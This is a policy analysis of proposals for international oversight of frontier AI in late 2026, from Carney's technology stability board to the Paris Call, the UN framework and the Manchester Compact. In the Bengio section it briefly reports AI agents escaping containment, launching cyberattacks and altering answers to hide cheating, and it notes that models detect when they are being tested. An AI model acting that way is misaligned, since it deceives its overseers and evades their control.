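The institution would differ from an FSB-like board in its membership and its role in verification. It would begin with the UN's 193 members, whereas the FSB has 24 countries and jurisdictions and answers to the G20. It would also go beyond the FSB's peer review by helping countries verify that others were keeping an agreement. The signatories may therefore have had in mind an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China.

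The third difference is that the new institution would have the power to convene states when a model reaches a capability threshold. The FSB's members meet on a regular schedule and look for risks together, but no bank's balance sheet automatically triggers a meeting. For the new institution to work as described, governments would have to agree on a threshold, and someone would have to test each new model against it and report the result.

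The threshold could have been the ability to take over a well-defended company network without human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed a test of roughly that kind at Britain's AI Security Institute, which published the result on 1 December. OpenAI and the British institute would have been the first to know, and neither the American nor the British government was an original signatory. The institution could have called an emergency meeting only if one of them had chosen to tell it, and unless it had been told weeks earlier, the meeting would have come too late to affect the model's release.

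Other leaders at the UN that week wanted different things. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey, whose foreign minister had signed the statement, called for a UN convention on AI. A convention would legally bind the countries that joined it, so it would be stronger than anything the FSB produces, but it would probably take much longer to agree. Pakistan supported slowing the development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub to spread the technology's benefits. Canada would have to address these concerns if it wanted more than rich countries to join, because a body that evaluates frontier models offers little to a government worried mainly that it can't afford them.

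### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people joined by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, but his government did not sign the resulting declaration.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. France, Britain and Japan, three of the G7 countries missing in September, had now signed a text on AI safety alongside Canada, but Germany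 was not on the Paris list.

The signatories made commitments in three areas:

- **Testing.** They will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will also publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and build a shared public repository.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose the known risks of their models and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will also be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
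- **Warnings.** Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents and set up rapid alerts. Governments will offer confidential channels to employees who report dangers.

The Paris Call's signatories agreed with the first two premises of Carney's argument for an international body, that frontier models cross national borders and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. But they stopped well short of his conclusion. In September Carney and the other leaders had wanted to explore creating an institution, while the Paris signatories saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be" for incident reports.

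This does not necessarily mean that governments had lost interest in seven weeks. The Paris text had to suit a partly different group of countries and several large AI companies, and negotiators usually weaken a text to get more signatories. In return, the Paris negotiators got promises from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, even though the US government had rejected international control of AI. Those promises have no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was too weak.

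The published versions differ slightly. In the French and Dutch texts, the signatories agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but Canada's version omits verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) appeared about an hour after the Canadian page, so Canada may have posted an earlier draft. Carney seems unlikely to have objected to the word, since he signed a statement in September that called for an institution to enable verification.

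The Paris signatories also recognised the role of the existing network of AI institutes in making test results comparable. If the institutes write the tests and the Paris governments organise the alerts, a technology stability board would have less to do. Canada could still argue that the board should connect this work and review whether governments and companies keep their promises, because the Paris Call doesn't assign that job to anyone.

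### Barbados and the UN's scientific panel

On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on UN members to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework should be backed by independent, credible oversight, he said, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported his suggestion that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

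This is close to the work Carney and Solomon have described. Guterres also wanted countries to learn from serious incidents and near misses, but he is not reported to have mentioned their board. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that he wanted countries to use comparable evaluations and common terms while keeping their own national approaches, much as the FSB's members do.

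Guterres put more emphasis than Carney on who gets to decide, saying that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. Barbados has no vote on the FSB's decisions, and it would have none on AI either if the new body closely copied the FSB. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted all countries to be free to develop, test and use the technology in their own way, according to Xinhua. Participants proposed regional pools of the processors that run AI models, to give smaller countries at least a basic supply of computing power.

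The UN already gets scientific advice from its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts began a three-year term on 12 February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Guterres said the panel's first report found that safeguards were lagging behind the technology's capabilities. On 22 November the panel published a shorter brief on how countries are building their capacity to govern technology, including their capacity to check whether AI systems are safe across languages and cultures.

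The panel could give members of a technology stability board a risk assessment that no single government had written. It would not replace the board, because its experts advise governments and have no authority to make a company hand over an unreleased model. A short brief between major reports is encouraging, since one of the main doubts about a climate-style panel for AI is that it would publish too slowly.

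The one-year deadline is ambitious. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. The General Assembly can adopt a framework by majority vote, so the United States could not block it there as it could in the G20. But the Assembly's resolutions on such matters aren't binding, and a framework that the main AI powers voted against would have little effect on their companies. The American position has changed before. Mills notes that the United States led the Assembly's March 2024 resolution on safe AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored.

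### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI, and on 30 November he named it the "Manchester Compact". Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek the agreement, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, and Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

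Burnham does not appear to have mentioned a technology stability board, and he has said little about how countries would enforce the compact. But the compact could supply the first AI standards for such a board, which, like the FSB, would need agreed standards before its members could review one another. The board could then check whether countries had put them into practice. Nobody audited the declarations that many governments signed at earlier AI summits, and the compact could end up the same way without some body to do this.

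Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham wanted international principles before a British AI bill. This order could help him negotiate, since he can adapt British law to whatever the G20 agrees. But it also means he is asking other countries to accept independent checks while Britain's own institute still needs companies' permission to test their models.

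| Initiative | Main functions | Members | Deadline | Relation to Carney's idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | An institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states | 20 countries and the European Commission at first; later more than 30 countries | None | Carney signed it; the text doesn't name the board |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Common evaluations, incident reports and alerts | Nine countries by 10 November, plus companies and civil society groups | None | Canada signed it; a "cooperation mechanism" is only a possibility |
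| Guterres's framework, 23 November | Safety measures, testing and independent oversight | All UN members, if they agree | November 2027 | Similar functions; no reported link |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | G20 countries, if they agree | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Could supply standards for a board; no reported link |

### Why the G20 chair matters

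The G20 has no treaty, headquarters or permanent staff. The country that holds its presidency for the year sets the agenda, runs the meetings and writes the first drafts of joint texts. Ministers and officials negotiate those texts for months before the leaders meet. A proposal that the presiding country dislikes may therefore never reach the leaders, even if most members support it.

This matters more for a body like the FSB than for one based on a treaty. The FSB's charter creates no legal obligations, and much of the board's authority therefore comes from the G20 leaders who endorsed the charter and receive its reports. Those leaders created the FSB in London in April 2009, when Britain held the presidency, and endorsed its first charter that September at a summit the United States hosted in Pittsburgh. A technology stability board would need similar support, or some other group of leaders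 to report to.

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and has used it to argue against such a board. On 1 September, two weeks before Carney's interview, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). The official was speaking ahead of the leaders' summit in Miami in December.

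That same week, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, adopted a joint statement, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The ministers warned against excessively strict rules for emerging technologies such as AI, according to RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*. Canada is a G20 member, so its representatives presumably accepted this wording. Carney can argue that a board without legal powers is not an excessively strict rule, but the statement was meant to prepare for the Miami summit, and it gives him little support there.

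The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, also in North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026). On the opening day, Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, sent the G20 his warning that frontier AI was a danger to finance. In the same days, the American hosts were trying to stop members from creating another board to deal with AI.

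Carney will have a much friendlier G20 chair in 2027, when Britain takes over. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20. Burnham can put a board on the agenda, ask officials to draft a charter and invite non-members such as Norway and Kenya. But the G20 works by consensus, and he cannot make the United States agree. China may not be an easy partner either. Its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, called in Chapel Hill for a global system based on broad consensus and for the UN to be the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

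If the Americans object, Britain could ask the leaders only to welcome a board that willing countries had set up themselves, without making it a G20 body. Britain could also publish its own chair's statement, which would show who supported the board but give it less authority than the FSB received in 2009. The G7 will probably be a harder place to launch the board, because under the usual rotation the United States should take over that presidency from France in 2027.

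Waiting for G20 leaders to approve the board could also delay it. They usually meet near the end of the year, so the board might not exist until about a year after Solomon said it was needed very quickly. Burnham could call them together sooner. Gordon Brown, the British prime minister in 2009, held his summit in London that April, but a financial crisis gave the other leaders a reason to come.

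## What did researchers, companies and Canadian critics say?

Researchers and company heads often discussed international oversight of AI in the autumn of 2026, but few of their reported remarks were about Carney's technology stability board. Yoshua Bengio asked the UN Security Council for licences and proof of safety, and David Krueger, another Montreal researcher, wanted companies to stop building more powerful models altogether. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, worried that a few American companies would write the rules. Critics could also accuse Canada of wanting other countries to oversee frontier models in ways that it has not written into its own law.

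### Bengio at the Security Council

Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, addressed the Council on 23 September. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies of exaggerating such stories for marketing, but said independent experts had validated them. He was right about some of the evidence, since Britain's AI Security Institute has no product to sell and had described a serious incident of its own in August. It is harder to establish that the dangers are "real and imminent", because the publicly known incidents had done little lasting harm.

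His main requests were:

- Before training or releasing a system, developers should prove its safety to independent experts.
- Governments should license frontier AI, as they do medicines, aviation and nuclear energy.
- Developers should carry liability insurance.
- Developers should report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism.
- Countries should work together on AI that is safe by design, and guarantee it through international agreements.

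Bengio welcomed that week's statements by Guterres and by the leaders who wanted control of frontier AI. He did not mention Carney's board in the speech. Shared incident reports would suit a body like the Financial Stability Board (FSB), but only a government can license a company or make it buy insurance.

Bengio also wanted to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that a system is safe before training it. In the pre-release evaluation that Evan Solomon, Carney's AI minister, has described, testers look for dangers, and a developer can go ahead if they find none. Nobody can yet show convincingly that the most capable models are safe, partly because models often detect when they are being tested. Applied strictly, Bengio's rule might therefore stop the most advanced work until the science improved.

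Insurance would probably help most with moderate harms, because no insurer could pay for the kind of catastrophe Bengio fears most. An insurer could price the risk of a hospital's computers failing for a week, and would want to see the developer's test results first. Canadian law already makes the operator of a nuclear power station liable for up to $1 billion of damage and requires it to hold insurance or other financial security.

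Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. He said "the race is not a law of nature" and that companies that say they would slow down if they could are able to do so now. OpenAI's pause on its strongest models in September suggests that a company can stop for a while, though OpenAI said the pause had a real cost. Bengio didn't expect voluntary restraint to last and wanted governments to agree on limits. The need for that agreement is also the best reason for Carney's proposed board.

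Bengio has an interest in the outcome. Canada is investing $150 million in his work on safer AI, and one of his requests was for more such research. But he had been warning about AI for years before that funding, and licensing and insurance would not obviously benefit his non-profit, LawZero.

### Krueger's moratorium

Krueger teaches at the University of Montreal and belongs to Mila, Quebec's AI institute. On 14 September, Vennavally-Rao (2026) quoted him in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* as calling for "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the industry to slow down. Krueger welcomed the calls for a slowdown but said the plans were "not going far enough, fast enough". He was criticising the companies' plans, not Carney's board, which had barely entered the news.

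One argument for his position is that if companies work at half speed, a dangerous ability that would have arrived in one year arrives in two. The extra year helps only if researchers use it to learn how to control such a model. Nobody can promise that they will, but a moratorium would remove the deadline.

An indefinite ban would also be much harder to enforce than pre-release evaluation. Governments would have to define frontier development, verify that companies in the United States and China had stopped, and keep checking for as long as the ban lasted. Verification would get harder as better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. Calling the ban "indefinite" also leaves open what would have to happen before work could resume, whereas Bengio's proposal would let a developer proceed once it had demonstrated safety.

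A board that evaluated finished models would do little to achieve Krueger's goal, which is for nobody to build them. It could still be a step towards that goal if it gave governments practice in collecting incident reports and checking large training runs. The danger is that politicians would treat the board as enough. Carney has not said whether he would ever support a halt.

### What the companies have asked for

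Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models, spoke at the same Council meeting as Bengio. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He wanted elected governments to shape those decisions and rival countries to cooperate. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reported that he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for human control and international testing standards.

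OpenAI has come closest to Carney's idea. Altman proposed a standards forum to G7 leaders in June, and the company suggested common limits on capability in late November. In its reported account of the June lunch, OpenAI attributes the FSB comparison to Carney and does not say whether it agreed with him.

Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* that he also proposed a ban on AI bioweapons. Governments might accept a ban more easily than a board, because hardly any would openly defend using AI to make such weapons. But a ban would not cover cyber attacks or loss of control, and somebody would still have to test whether a model could help a terrorist.

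In June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted the United States to lead an alliance on AI rules. In early 2025, Hassabis had suggested a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a monitoring body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Google nevertheless did not sign November's Paris Call. Microsoft did, and its 2024 collection, *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI*, drew lessons from institutions such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. None of these positions is an endorsement of a technology stability board.

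The industry is divided. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money. The article also says that Donald Trump brought several top executives together in September to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

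A company risks little by asking for international rules that don't yet exist. It would show more commitment by agreeing in advance to hand over unreleased models and to delay a release after a bad result. The Paris signatories promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", which leaves the companies room to refuse.

### Capture and exaggeration

Gomez spoke on 16 September, on the same Montreal panel as Solomon. He was responding to Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules and did not address the board in the remarks paNOW reported. He accused a few Silicon Valley companies of "trying to pull up the ladder behind them" through regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

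A testing rule that applies equally to all developers could still protect the larger ones. Suppose every new model needs a $5 million evaluation. That is 0.1% of the budget for a developer that spends $5 billion on a model, but 10% for one that spends $50 million. The larger developer also has more staff to help design the tests, so the tests may come to suit the way it already works.

The FSB avoids part of this problem by putting its heaviest requirements on the largest banks. A technology stability board could likewise examine only frontier models, and might then never test Cohere's. The leading developers could still influence the tests, because they employ many of the people who understand the models best. Gomez wanted a "multi-stakeholder approach", which usually gives seats to companies, academics and civil society groups. This would bring in smaller developers but depart from the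 FSB, where only public authorities are members.

Gomez does not oppose international standards. After the G7 lunch in June, where he sat beside Carney, he said there was a consensus on aligning standards among democracies, Hemmadi reported. He cited economic gains, child safety and cyber threats. He also said that a democracy needed to hold second place in AI behind the United States, which was not yet the case. Gomez wanted common standards partly to help democracies compete, which fits poorly with Carney's later appeal to China.

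Cohere has its own reasons to hold these views. It competes with the companies Gomez criticised, and The Logic's *Canada wants to be the world’s government AI lab* reported that Canada and Britain had both committed to work with it on using its technology in government. Whatever his motives, Gomez's argument about capture would apply to any board that relied on the leading companies for its tests.

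Gomez also thought some of the alarm was misleading. He said people who put the chance of extinction at 10% were presenting a "gut vibe check" as if they had measured something. He is right that nobody can calculate that figure from past cases, but nobody can calculate a reassuring one either, so the lack of data doesn't show that the danger is small. A board could do without either figure, because it can test directly whether a model breaks into a protected network.

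The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that new AI abilities change the world slowly because organisations take years to adopt them, which gives society time to adapt. They opposed keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure, and preferred to make society more resilient. The break-ins of 2026 weaken their case in cybersecurity, where attackers can use a new ability without waiting for organisations to adopt it. But their focus on resilience overlaps with the more modest versions of Carney's board, which would spread warnings and help hospitals repair their software.

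Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, also reached a practical conclusion without discussing extinction. Some months before Carney's interview, after Anthropic's Mythos model had worried financial regulators, he said that Mythos was not a one-off and that officials had to work out "how we're going to manage this on an ongoing basis" (Narcity, *World must grapple with AI risks*). That is an argument for a permanent arrangement of some kind, though not necessarily a new international body.

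Some Canadian business leaders have long worried that regulation would drive away investment. When Ottawa published a voluntary code for generative AI in 2023, Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, refused to support it and said Canada needed more builders, not more referees. A board limited to frontier models would place no direct duties on most Canadian companies, which use models built by others. The board could hurt them by delaying a model they wanted. But they lost access to Anthropic's models in June, when no international board existed, so they might benefit from a shared system that made access more predictable.

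### Canada's record at home

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in Canada in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have gone further than anything officials have said about the board. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. A minister could have ordered a company to stop offering a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines for breaking the main requirements could have reached $10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

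Critics faulted the government for leaving the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, drafting the bill with little public consultation, and giving oversight of the AI industry to the department responsible for promoting it. Ministers proposed amendments in late 2023, including rules for general-purpose systems, but the bill was still in committee when Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued in January 2025, which ended the session and killed the bill.

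Carney took office two months later, so he did not cause the failure, but his government changed direction. In June 2025 Solomon said Canada would not pursue comprehensive AI regulation on its own, according to *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025). Carney hosted the G7 summit that month in Kananaskis, Alberta. The G7 Research Group counted only eight commitments that recognised any risks among the 47 in the leaders' statement on AI. Carney needed wording that every leader, including Trump, would accept, but the statement's emphasis on prosperity matched what Solomon was saying in Canada.

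| Canadian measure | What it offers on frontier models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, 2022 | Risk assessments, and a minister's power to stop a dangerous system | Died in January 2025 |
| Voluntary code for generative AI, 2023 | Promises by companies that choose to sign | No legal force |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Research and testing with developers' cooperation | Operating |
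| Bill C-34, 2026 | A duty on chatbot companies to act responsibly | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Investment in Bengio's work, 2026 | Research into safer AI | $150 million from Canada |

The AI Safety Institute is the closest measure to the proposed board. The government founded it within the industry department and gave it no legal power to demand a model from a developer or block a release. Its original budget was $50 million over five years, or $10 million a year, while Britain's institute has had around £66 million a year. The 2026 strategy also provided $50 million. Even if this is new money, the two sums together are probably less than Britain's institute spends in a year.

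Canada is spending more on AI adoption. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a page from the industry department (ISED), lists $174 million over three years to help Canadian businesses adopt AI, or $58 million a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the government is also giving Bengio's work at LawZero three times the institute's original budget. But LawZero, as a research organisation, can't inspect a company's model on the public's behalf.

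### Solomon's answer

Reporters asked Solomon on 23 September whether Canada was leading the international effort. He pointed to legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and said Canada was taking a "very leading" role by investing in Bengio's research, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). This domestic work is a reasonable defence against the charge that Canada has done nothing, but it does not answer the question about leading other countries.

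His modesty may have been deliberate. Trump had rejected international control of AI the day before, and a board that looked like a Canadian project would have been easier for him to dismiss. Others could also lead the effort. On 16 September, with Carney in the audience, Ursula von der Leyen had said that Europe was in a position to shape global efforts. She wanted to work with Canada, Britain and others on "model evaluation, verification, early warning, AI security and much more", which covers most of the tasks Canadian officials have mentioned. Canada could reasonably prefer to share the credit with a partner that has a larger market and an AI law.

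In June, three months before Carney's call, Canada's ambassador to the UN, David Lametti, called AI a significant priority for his team (Robertson, 2026, *UN ambassador Lametti*). Solomon pressed for the board again in December at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa (Karadeglija), which gave him a chance to present it as a response to an immediate threat.

The government's best reply to the charge of inconsistency is Solomon's 2025 argument that a country of Canada's size gains little by acting alone. Most frontier developers are based elsewhere and could withhold a model from Canada if its rules were too demanding. On this reasoning, an international board would be the right place to start, and weak domestic rules would be a reason to want one.

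This reply explains why Canada hasn't tried to license frontier models by itself, but other jurisdictions of similar size have done more. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 and includes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing, although the government suspended fines for at least the first year. California, which has slightly fewer people than Canada, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. California has the advantage that many of the companies are based there, but South Korea legislated with much less of that advantage.

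The gap would matter if the board worked like the FSB, whose members review one another. In a peer review of frontier AI rules, Canada would have to explain why its institute still depends on companies' goodwill. On 10 November Solomon said that "our number one priority is Canadian safety" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). Parliament could back that promise by requiring developers that sell in Canada to report serious incidents to the institute, without needing agreement from Washington or Beijing.
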